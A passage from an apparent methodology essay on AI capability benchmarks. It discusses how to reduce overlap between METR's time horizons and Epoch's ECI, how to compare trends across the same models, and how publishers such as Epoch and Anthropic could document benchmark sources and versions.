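A split could also reduce the overlap between METR's and Epoch's measures. METR could calculate one set of horizons from half its task families for Epoch to include in the ECI, and a second set from the other half to compare with the index. A badly scored task would then affect either the index or the horizons compared with it, but not both. Each set would be less precise, which would matter most for the newest models because METR has so few long tasks.

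Two trends can differ because one organization tested a model that the other skipped. Fitting both trends to the same models rules out that explanation and allows their deviations to be compared. It does not make the series more independent, because a peculiarity of one model, such as heavy training for well-known tests, can still affect both. An analyst could check for this by splitting the releases alternately between the two series. If METR's trend on one set of models matched UK AISI's on the other, no single release could explain both results.

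Epoch generates its list of benchmarks from the same file that runs the ECI, so the list always matches the current index. This is better than what most published charts provide, but readers can't use the list to find out which benchmarks were in an older chart. Publishing a dated copy of the list with each release would solve this. For each input, a publisher could also state who wrote the tasks, who timed people doing them, who ran the models, and which version of any outside data it used.

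Bracchiglione and colleagues needed more than a week of full-time work to build the tables for one overview, because most reviews do not separate the studies they analysed from their other references. This may be part of the reason reporting of overlap has hardly improved. Pieper and colleagues found that 28 of 60 overviews from 2009 to 2011 did not mention overlap, and in early 2023, 85 of 193 did not. AI publishers have far fewer inputs to document. Anthropic could replace most of the unknown marks for the AECI without releasing any questions, by naming the outside benchmarks in it and saying who wrote, timed and ran its internal tests.
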